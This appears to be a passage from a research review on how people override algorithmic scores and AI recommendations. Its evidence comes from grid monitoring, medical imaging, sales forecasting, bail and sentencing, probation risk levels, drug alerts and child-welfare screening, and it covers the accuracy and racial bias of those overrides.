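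Flora and colleagues found that computed probabilities helped people, but testing whether people also improved the probabilities would require comparing the finished outlooks with the unedited guidance. McCloskey, in a student paper on hail forecasts, cites evidence that machine-learning probabilities for the coming day are at least as good as those of human forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center. McCloskey suggests that the forecasters can still add value by considering variables the model leaves out.

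### An expert who supplied the confidence score

*Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) describes an experiment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre. The researchers used a model that examines disturbances on the electricity grid, decides whether a generator has suddenly disconnected, and attaches a confidence score to each answer. They tested whether an expert who had studied the model's mistakes could produce a better score.

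The expert was a power engineer who had trained grid operators. He first studied 62 events on a digital whiteboard, each labelled with the correct answer and whether the model had got it right. The model had misclassified 14. He sorted the events into groups and noticed that the model's false alarms often had a spike, a bump or distortion in the signal. He then received 62 other events without labels and estimated the probability that the model would classify each correctly. For one event with a large spike, he gave 0.6 because the model had been right on three of the five similar events he had studied.

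The expert's scores did not predict the model's errors. The model was slightly more likely to be wrong on events he scored higher, which is the wrong direction, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.29). The model's own confidence score did predict its errors (p = 0.002), but the average of the two scores had a stronger statistical relation to them (p < 0.001). The project's leader, who had no background in power grids, followed the same procedure. His scores didn't predict the errors either, and averaging them with the model's brought no improvement.

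Fallon and colleagues take the result for the averaged score as a sign that expert ratings had some value. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one expert and 62 events, only 14 of which the model got wrong. A smaller p-value also doesn't establish that one score predicts better than another. It is odd that a score pointing slightly the wrong way helped, and the researchers planned to investigate why. All the events came from the model's training data, so its errors on new events might follow a different pattern.

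PNNL's publicity was much more positive. *Want Better AI?* (2023) reported that in some analyses the accuracy of the confidence score "doubled when a human provided the score". This press release describes results that the team presented at a conference in 2023. PNNL's project page lists a conference paper with the same title as the 2022 report, and the press release gives the same number of events (124) and the same model reliability (85%) as that report. But the expert's scores did worse than the model's in the 2022 results, so the conference analyses would have to differ a great deal from the earlier ones to support a doubling.

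The task was also harder than a typical override because the expert had to predict whether the model would be right without seeing its answer. A team leader who can see that a detector has boxed the wrong person doesn't need to know when the detector tends to fail. The grid expert could often tell from the signal whether a generator had disconnected, so comparing his own answer with the model's might have exposed more errors than his knowledge of its weaknesses did.

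### Nearly perfect overrides of an image classifier

People did far better in an experiment where they could check the answer for themselves. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people recruited online to sort distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Each person saw 256 pictures, 192 of them with help from a classifier. The display shaded each category green, using darker shades for categories to which the classifier gave a higher probability. Participants chose a category, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and then saw the right answer.

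The researchers trained three classifiers, one less accurate than people on this task, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked with only one. All three made people more accurate than they were alone. Participants with the weakest classifier also did better than that classifier, so they can't have simply accepted all its answers.

To judge how well people chose between their own answer and the classifier's, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues calculated a ceiling: the share of pictures that the person, the classifier, or both would have got right working alone. For example, if the person and the classifier would each get 70 of 100 pictures right, with 55 in common, the ceiling is 85. To reach it, the person must pick the right source in all 30 cases where only one is correct. Participants came close to this ceiling with all three classifiers and at every level of distortion.

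This is an impressive result, but the display may have made it easier to achieve. When the classifier was unsure, it shaded several categories, so a participant could reject the top category and still use the second as a hint. Someone who can't identify a blurred shape may also recognise it as a clock once the word "clock" is highlighted. A confidence score of 0.43 for a possible victim does not come with alternatives. The participants also overrode the classifier's choice of category but did not change its probabilities.

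Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people did well because they are experts at recognising everyday objects, stating their confidence made them think, and the feedback taught them what the classifier was good at. The experiment didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so it can't show which mattered.

### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

Companies have adjusted computed forecasts for decades, and this practice has produced far more data than any experiment. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software predicted the demand for each product, and staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production then met and could change the number. They were adjusting a predicted quantity, not a reliability estimate, so the two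 cases are alike only in that people start from a computed number and change it.

Planners' adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, and planners more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a general bias towards optimism.

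Large adjustments probably help more than small ones because planners tend to make them in response to information the software lacks. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,000 units. A planner who knows about a half-price promotion missing from the software's data might raise the forecast to 1,500. Another planner might raise it to 1,030 because recent sales look strong, but the software has already used those sales, so the change mostly adds noise. If this is the explanation, telling planners to make bigger changes would not help, because a large adjustment helps only when there is a strong reason for it.

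Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that the manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, while the retailer adjusted only 8% to 14% of its weekly ones. The manufacturers typically raised forecasts by about 20% or lowered them by about 14%. Exceptional events can hardly explain changes to 92% of forecasts. This fits the concern, raised in the broken-leg argument, that people find too many exceptions, although the overrides still improved accuracy on average in most of the companies.

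The direction of a change may matter for a similar reason. Planners may raise a forecast because they hope a promotion will succeed, with little evidence beyond a marketing plan. Lowering a forecast often means accepting bad news, such as the loss of a customer, so they may want better evidence before doing it. Nobody has shown that the same is true of confidence scores, but a rescuer who hopes to find someone alive might well raise a score on weaker evidence than they would need to lower it.

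### Radiologists who had both a history and a prediction

Sales records show the result of an adjustment but not how the person weighed the evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by asking professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and state the probability of various conditions. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used.

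The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not improve them overall, even though the predictions contained useful information. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' probabilities with those that correct updating would have produced. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading and neglected the correlation between the two, although both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training or design can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

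### What the successes share

Where overrides helped, people could examine the evidence independently of the system's number. The hotline workers had the caller and the original records, the participants in the image experiment had the picture, and the sales planners knew about promotions and customers. The grid expert had only a general idea of when the model failed, and his scores did not predict its errors. Access to extra evidence isn't enough, though, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had it and still gave the computed prediction the wrong weight.

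Feedback probably helps, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient. The hotline workers corrected many low scores without being told that the scores were wrong. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. The PNNL team nevertheless planned to add practice rounds with feedback and require experts to predict the model's errors to a minimum standard before scoring new events.

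Learning when to rely on a system can also take longer than most experiments allow. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about new AI guidance and found that forecasters form a view of its trustworthiness over time. Most participants in the NOAA tests had a single week with the software.

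Experience of doing the job without the tool may be the easiest of these advantages to lose. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline workers had learned to read the county's records before the score existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also ask what would have happened if the tool had displayed its inputs. Workers might have noticed a zero where a family's history should have been, or they might have trusted the summary and never opened the records.

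## How often do overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one?

A person who overrides an accurate system will often be overriding a correct answer. The data in Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, can be used to count such mistakes. In the study, 13 doctors decided whether each of 100 eardrum photographs showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three were professors and ten were residents (doctors still training in their specialty), five senior and five junior.

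Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same photographs, this time with an AI's answer on the screen. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 correctly. It gave no confidence score, so the doctors were overriding a recommendation rather than a reliability estimate.

In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the doctor's original answer differed from the AI's. On the second reading, the doctors accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were right 95.9% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right 31.7% of the time.

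| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Disagreements in which they rejected the AI | 26 of 76 (34%) | 30 of 187 (16%) | 48 of 236 (20%) |
| Right after rejecting it | 42% | 47% | 17% |
| Right after accepting it | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 90% | 94% | 87% |

The professors rejected the AI's answer about twice as often as the senior residents did, but were no more likely to be right when they did. They scored well above the senior residents without the AI but slightly below them with it. These results come from only three professors and 26 rejections, so they could easily differ in another group. The junior residents were right least often when they rejected the AI's answer, in 8 of 48 cases.

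The doctors rejected the AI's answer more often when it was wrong. The published counts imply that it was wrong in 35 to 40 of the 104 cases where they rejected it, but in only 16 of the 395 where they accepted it. The gap between their accuracy when they accepted its answer (95.9%) and when they rejected it (31.7%) therefore makes their judgement look worse than it was. Still, accepting the AI's answer in all 104 cases would have given them at least 64 right answers instead of 33.

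The 104 rejections also leave out some overrides. In 33 assessments, a doctor had originally given the right answer, the AI gave the same answer, and the doctor then chose a wrong one on the second reading. Yi and colleagues attribute this to doctors' ordinary inconsistency between readings. When these cases are included, the doctors overrode about 8% of the AI's correct answers and corrected between 51% and 58% of its wrong ones. Only about a quarter of the answers they overrode were wrong. Because the AI made so few errors, overriding even 8% of its correct answers added more errors than the corrections removed.

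### What the photographs left out

This was a reader study, in which doctors interpret images under test conditions. The doctors had no information that the AI lacked. They saw the same still images and couldn't ask about symptoms, test the patient's hearing or move the endoscope for a better view. They could take up to a minute per photograph, but the median was three seconds.

The way the researchers set the right answers may have favoured the AI. Two ear specialists labelled every photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. The same two specialists had labelled the images used to train the AI. A professor who disagreed with them therefore counted as wrong, and the researchers used no further examination or other objective test to check who was right. Discarding the disputed photographs also removed cases in which an experienced doctor's opinion might have been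 most useful.

### Mistakes that leave no record

Yi and colleagues knew the correct answer for every photograph. In many other settings, the outcome becomes known only if the decision goes one way, which creates a selection problem when counting mistakes. Suppose a risk score recommends releasing 50 defendants before trial, and a judge detains them all. If 40 would have stayed out of trouble, the judge has made 40 wrong overrides, but no court record will show that they were wrong. If the judge instead releases 50 people against the recommendation and police rearrest 20, all 20 failures are on record.

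This can also distort what people learn from experience. A judge hears about releases that went badly but not about needless detentions, which may encourage more detention. At a collapsed building, feedback could instead encourage leaders to dismiss detections. A leader who sends a crew to dig soon learns if the spot is empty, but one who dismisses a detection may never learn that someone was there. Such a leader could come to think that low-scoring detections are even less reliable than they are.

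*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to estimate the missing outcomes for bail decisions. The researchers studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

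Because some judges release more people than others, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among the people released with the rate they would expect if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or a new arrest.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so judges on similar shifts received similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given score, while others released fewer. For defendants below that score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, and fitted a straight line. They extended the line to a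 release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group. They repeated this for a range of scores.

They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The estimates also suggest that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although that share is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

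One comparison suggests that overrides can go badly. Among the 83% of defendants who were released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%. The researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. The defendants the judges jailed may therefore have been less risky, as a group, than those they released, though the 1.2-point gap is close to the margin of error.

These results depend on the estimates for detained defendants. If those estimates are replaced with the extreme assumptions that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of the method extends the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and applies the extreme assumptions to the remaining defendants. Under this version, at least 87% of judges still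 did worse. Neither version can identify which individual overrides were wrong, because both estimate the combined effect of a judge's decisions.

### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This probably wasn't just luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues could not measure most individual judges' performance precisely. Their "high-skill" judges are those with a reasonable chance of having beaten the algorithm, so the group may include some who didn't.

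These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Of the background characteristics, only police work did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The researchers then tested whether the judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. For each group of judges, they built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else influenced them was probably useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the other influences mostly added noise.

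There were some clues about what influenced the weaker judges. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to court staff's warnings about, for example, a threat to a victim. They also detained more low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker ones placed more on demographic factors such as race.

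Better prediction may not explain the whole difference. The better judges also more often made release conditional on programs such as drug treatment or counselling. If those conditions helped people stay out of trouble, they account for some of the judges' success.

Like the doctors in the ear study, most of these judges had limited information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant during it. The report did contain facts that the algorithm had not used, including a detailed description of the charges. A judge who spent an hour with a defendant might learn more than these judges did.

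### Probation officers who raise the risk level

Judges in bail cases override a recommendation, while probation officers in many places can change the computed risk level itself. Changing the level is closer to changing a reliability estimate, though the level is still a forecast about a person.

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision after a conviction. A tool scores each person on 15 factors and assigns one of four risk levels, from low to high. Officers can change the level with a supervisor's approval. They did so for 10.6% of people, and raised the level in about 99% of those cases.

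Studies of similar tools in Canada also found that overrides were common, and that officers usually raised the level:

| Study | People assessed | Share whose level officers changed | Share of changes that were upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |
| Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) | 26,150 | 16.5% | 90% |
| Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% |
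| Guay and Parent (2018) | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |
| Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) | 597 young people | 32.5% | 93% |

None of the five studies found that overrides improved prediction overall, and most found that they made it worse. The usual measure of prediction is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person whom police later rearrested has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person whom they didn't, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means the levels always put such pairs in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

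Among the people whose level federal officers changed, the AUC fell from 0.67 for the computed levels to 0.56 for the officers' levels. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) pooled studies that had analysed such people separately and found a similar drop, from 0.67 to 0.59. That review covered 21 studies of eight tools.

Much of the federal drop came from overrides that involved little judgement about the individual. Nearly half followed a policy that allowed officers to raise the level of anyone with a conviction for a sex offence. Officers put 93% of these people in the highest level. With almost everyone at the same level, the levels could hardly distinguish between them, so the AUC fell to 0.51. When officers gave their own reasons for an override, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

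The AUC for this group also compares overridden people only with one another, so it can't show whether officers were right to move them all above other people. A more direct check is the rearrest rate of people whom officers moved to the highest level. Police rearrested 16.9% of them within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study.

There are two reasons not to count all these overrides as mistakes. Officers may have raised a level because a new offence would be especially serious, even if it was unlikely, and a measure that counts any rearrest doesn't account for seriousness. Closer supervision may also have prevented some offences. Cohen and colleagues reject this second explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% whether they grouped people by the old levels or the new ones, but the two rates had to match because they covered the same people and the same outcomes.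 Testing whether supervision helped would require knowing what those people would have done with less of it.

This is a different form of the selection problem in the bail study. Everyone in the federal study was living in the community, so the researchers could see whether police rearrested them. But they could not see what outcome each person would have had at the level the tool had assigned.

Officers' written reasons give stronger grounds for doubt, because more than half concerned factors that the tool had already used. The most common reason was drug or alcohol problems, given in 25% of the discretionary overrides for which the researchers could identify reasons. The tool already measures these problems, so raising the level because of them risks counting the same evidence twice.

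In *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, Wormith and colleagues found that a general Canadian tool worked about as well for people with convictions for sex offences as for others. Some officers also believed that a general tool might not work for this group. Officers changed the risk level for 35% of people in the group, compared with 15% of other people, and these changes reduced predictive accuracy most for people with sex offence convictions.

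In Guay and Parent's study, officers lowered the risk level for 144 people and raised it for 93, but the AUC among those people still fell, so excessive caution can't explain every case. Changing the level in either direction makes prediction worse if officers choose the wrong people.

### Few errors to catch, and little skill at catching them

Experiments with known answers avoid the selection problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 such experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small difference.

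Combining people with AI gave better results than people alone when the people were more accurate to begin with, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The ear study fits this pattern, since the AI made all three groups of doctors much more accurate, but none of them matched the AI alone. The experiments covered many ways for people and AI to work together, so they don't measure the effect of overrides alone.

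A newer paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, measured how many errors people could have corrected. More than 420 people recruited online answered the same questions as GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The questions tested knowledge, fact-finding, understanding of long texts and the ability to spot deception. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

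Participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Overriding the model on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers tried rules that chose between the two answers using the model's stated confidence and, in some versions, the participants' confidence too. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four correct answers in 952 questions. The experiment was far too small to distinguish that from no gain.

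The rules did so badly partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This finding concerns a reliability estimate itself, unlike most findings on overrides.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether seeing the model's suggestions made people more accurate. For 122 questions on which the model was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. Their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for participants who did not see the suggestions and 37.7% for the model. Most of the gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly, where the suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5 points and could have been due to chance, so there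 is little evidence that the suggestions helped people reject wrong answers.

The participants were not experts, and some of the questions would challenge a scientist. Specialists might have caught many more errors, but a stronger model would probably have made fewer.

People with relevant skills did better in the two quiz tournaments described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-three experienced players worked in teams with AI systems that answered 30% to 80% of the questions correctly. For some questions, each team gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone.

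Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their opportunities to switch to a correct AI answer. But when one of the AI teammates agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%.

The tournament favoured teamwork because the question writers chose questions on which people and AI would have different strengths. In the ear study, by contrast, the AI was better than the doctors at the one task they shared. But as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence was little help when people and AI disagreed in the tournament. Using it to choose between their answers was about as good as guessing.

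### Drug alerts that deserve to be overridden

Doctors override drug safety alerts far more often than officers change risk levels, and reviewers have judged many of those overrides to be right. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug, or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. These alerts recommend reconsidering the prescription but don't include an estimate of their own reliability.

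*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that prescribers overrode about 53% of more than 150,000 alerts. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong et al., 2018) reported that reviewers judged about 82% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

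These results probably differ from those of the bail and probation studies mainly because so many alerts are unhelpful. Software may warn about an allergy that the patient turns out not to have, or about a drug combination that the doctor chose deliberately and is monitoring. When a large share of warnings are wrong or irrelevant, a doctor can ignore many of them without doing harm.

Even when many alerts were poor, doctors also overrode some they should have followed. In Nanji and colleagues' study, doctors overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Frequent irrelevant warnings can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings in general, so a doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless alerts may also dismiss a kidney warning that matters.

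"Appropriate" is also a different standard from those used in the other studies. Reviewers read the patient's records and judged whether the override was reasonable, so a patient could still come to harm after an appropriate override. Wong and colleagues found actual or potential injuries from the drugs about six times as often after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones, which suggests that the reviewers' judgements were meaningful.

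The selection problem remains, but here it hides the alerts that doctors obeyed needlessly. If a doctor overrides an alert, the patient takes the drug and any harm may show up in the records, so reviewers can find alerts that the doctor should have obeyed. If the doctor obeys the alert and prescribes something else, nobody finds out whether the original drug would have been safe.

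## Are overrides biased or inconsistent?

Overrides can leave a system's overall accuracy unchanged and still do harm, because they can shift errors from one group of people to another. Suppose a system gives 200 yes-or-no answers about people from two towns, Northside and Southside, and makes 10 errors in each. A reviewer who knows Northside well and has a low opinion of Southside then overrides 16 answers:

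| | Answers | System's errors | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after the overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 100 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Southside | 100 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Both towns | 200 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

The overrides leave accuracy at 90%, but they are biased against people from Southside, who are now affected by 14 of the 20 errors instead of 10.

Overrides can also shift everyone's scores in the same direction, as when an operator raises every possible victim's score to be on the safe side. They can be inconsistent too, if two operators, or the same operator on different days, treat similar cases differently.

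A consistent bias is easier to fix than inconsistency. Suppose the right probability is 0.45 and an operator who habitually goes 0.15 too high enters 0.60. This adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the average squared penalty. If two colleagues enter 0.60 and 0.30 for the same case, each adds the same 0.0225, even though their average is right. Subtracting 0.15 from every value would correct the first operator's estimates, but it would change the colleagues' values to 0.45 and 0.15, which fixes one and doubles the error in the other.

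The best evidence on these faults comes from courts and child-welfare offices, where people override recommendations and risk scores rather than reliability estimates.

### Bail in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky receive a prediction of whether each defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) measured how judges responded by comparing the change in bail decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation.

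The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4. Before the law took effect, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it, and there was a gap even between defendants with identical scores.

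Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if every judge had followed the recommendation. Albright calculates that this gap would have been 3.3 points across all risk levels, compared with the actual gap of 9.3 points.

This could happen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants the same. In a hypothetical example, judges follow the recommendation for half of defendants in one county and a fifth in another, regardless of race. If 90% of white defendants but only 40% of Black defendants are in the more lenient county, 47% of white defendants and 32% of Black defendants will avoid money bail.

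Differences between judges explain most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect in Kentucky. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. In over half the state's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Allowing for differences between counties gave a similar result.

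Those differences between judges may still be related to race. Kentucky elects its judges, and Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties expect less political protection from the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county was rural. The abstract and outline of a later version, Albright (2025), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, leave out the comparison by race.

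### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. If the score was below a cutoff, the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that this recommendation had some effect on judges, since defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it. But judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended one. The overall incarceration rate didn't change, and the paper found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

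This is partly because judges were lenient with young people. Defendants under 23 had higher scores because young people reoffend more often. Yet judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare them jail or prison than older people with the same score and the same recommended sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so what looks like a prediction error may have been deliberate leniency by judges who understood the risk.

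That defence doesn't work for a reliability estimate. A leader who wants to search a school before a warehouse should change the search order, not the drone's confidence scores.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated outcomes if judges had always followed the recommendations. Young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of 4 points. Black defendants' chance would have risen by 3.7 points relative to white defendants, but that result disappeared under other definitions of following the recommendations. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from most of the score's effect, but there is no firm evidence that it protected Black defendants.

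Statewide, racial gaps in sentencing did not detectably change after the score was introduced, though the estimates could have missed a moderate increase. In the courts where judges seemed to respond most to the score, sentences for Black defendants grew about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring defendants who were white.

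Estimates in the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) imply that in Virginia, among people with the same score and recommended sentence, sentences were about 15% longer for Black defendants. Among those who also had the same judge, the difference was about 12%. Most of the difference in Virginia, unlike in Kentucky, was therefore between people who came before the same judge. Judges may have been responding to details of the offences that the analysis lacked, so the 12% isn't a measure of prejudice alone.

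In the published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. The effect on the chance of incarceration depends on how strict adherence is defined, and in the appendix's simulations it ranges from a 19-point fall, if every low-risk defendant had avoided jail and prison, to a 5-point rise under one of the alternatives.

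### A smaller racial gap in Allegheny County

Many governments count on human decision-makers to catch unfair or mistaken predictions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that people can't reliably do what these documents ask. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County provides important evidence against this conclusion.

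*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that investigated every child with a risk score of 15 or more. The comparison used corrected scores because a software fault had distorted some of the scores workers saw. The share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children under the rule, but was 9 points higher under the workers' decisions.

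The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. The table shows the new results, from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (imaginary rule) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
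| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the score existed | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The gap in the workers' decisions was almost the same before and after the score was introduced. They seem to have avoided adopting the score's larger gap, rather than making their own decisions much more equal.

The comparison also depends on the cutoff. In the new data, the rule would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while the workers investigated about 47%. A stricter rule would have had a smaller gap, but probably still larger than the workers' gap. If the county had investigated only children with the mandatory label, the gap would have been 11.7 points. In the original data, the workers' gap was smaller than the rule's at every cutoff from 10 to 20.

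A smaller racial gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions. If children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate could leave some of them unprotected. The original analysis found the score alone more accurate than the workers by 4.5 points, while the new one found the workers more accurate by 2. Stapleton and colleagues decided they could draw no clear conclusion about accuracy. Earlier work by De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that workers' overrides in the county widened racial gaps.

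### What the workers thought they were correcting

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of the hotline's staff. Nine said the score was too high for families with long public records and too low for families with short ones. They explained that the county's data includes families' use of public health services but not their visits to private therapists. Staff also said the score gave too little weight to the allegation itself. In one case the researchers watched, the score was 20, the maximum, but the caseworker wanted to decline the investigation because the child was already in custody.

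Black families appear more often in public records, so correcting for long records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody intended it. One supervisor described the narrower gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers said they considered a family's race, to allow for prejudice among the people who report families. Another five members of staff said they didn't look at race.

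These explanations are plausible, but they aren't a record of why workers made the decisions in the data. The interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the last of those decisions, and by then the county was using a different version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff statistics on the racial gap before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have prompted some of the answers.

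The hotline workers differed from Kentucky's judges in ways that might matter. They had a specific criticism of how the score worked, a supervisor reviewed each case, and colleagues often discussed the difficult ones. Unlike the judges, they also didn't have to win elections. But the studies didn't vary these conditions, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

In a more recent field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), workers used an algorithmic tool to assess the cases of randomly selected families. Racial disparities and harm to children were lower when workers had the tool. Their discussions also shifted towards matters that complemented the tool's inputs, which suggests that they focused more on what it left out. The experiment tested the tool and workers' discretion together, so it can't isolate the effect of overrides.

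### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group, which researchers call selective adherence. For example, a judge might accept a "low risk" label for white defendants but doubt it for Black ones. Court data can show this pattern but not its cause, because real defendants differ in many ways. An experiment can test the cause by changing only the person's apparent group and keeping the rest of the case the same.

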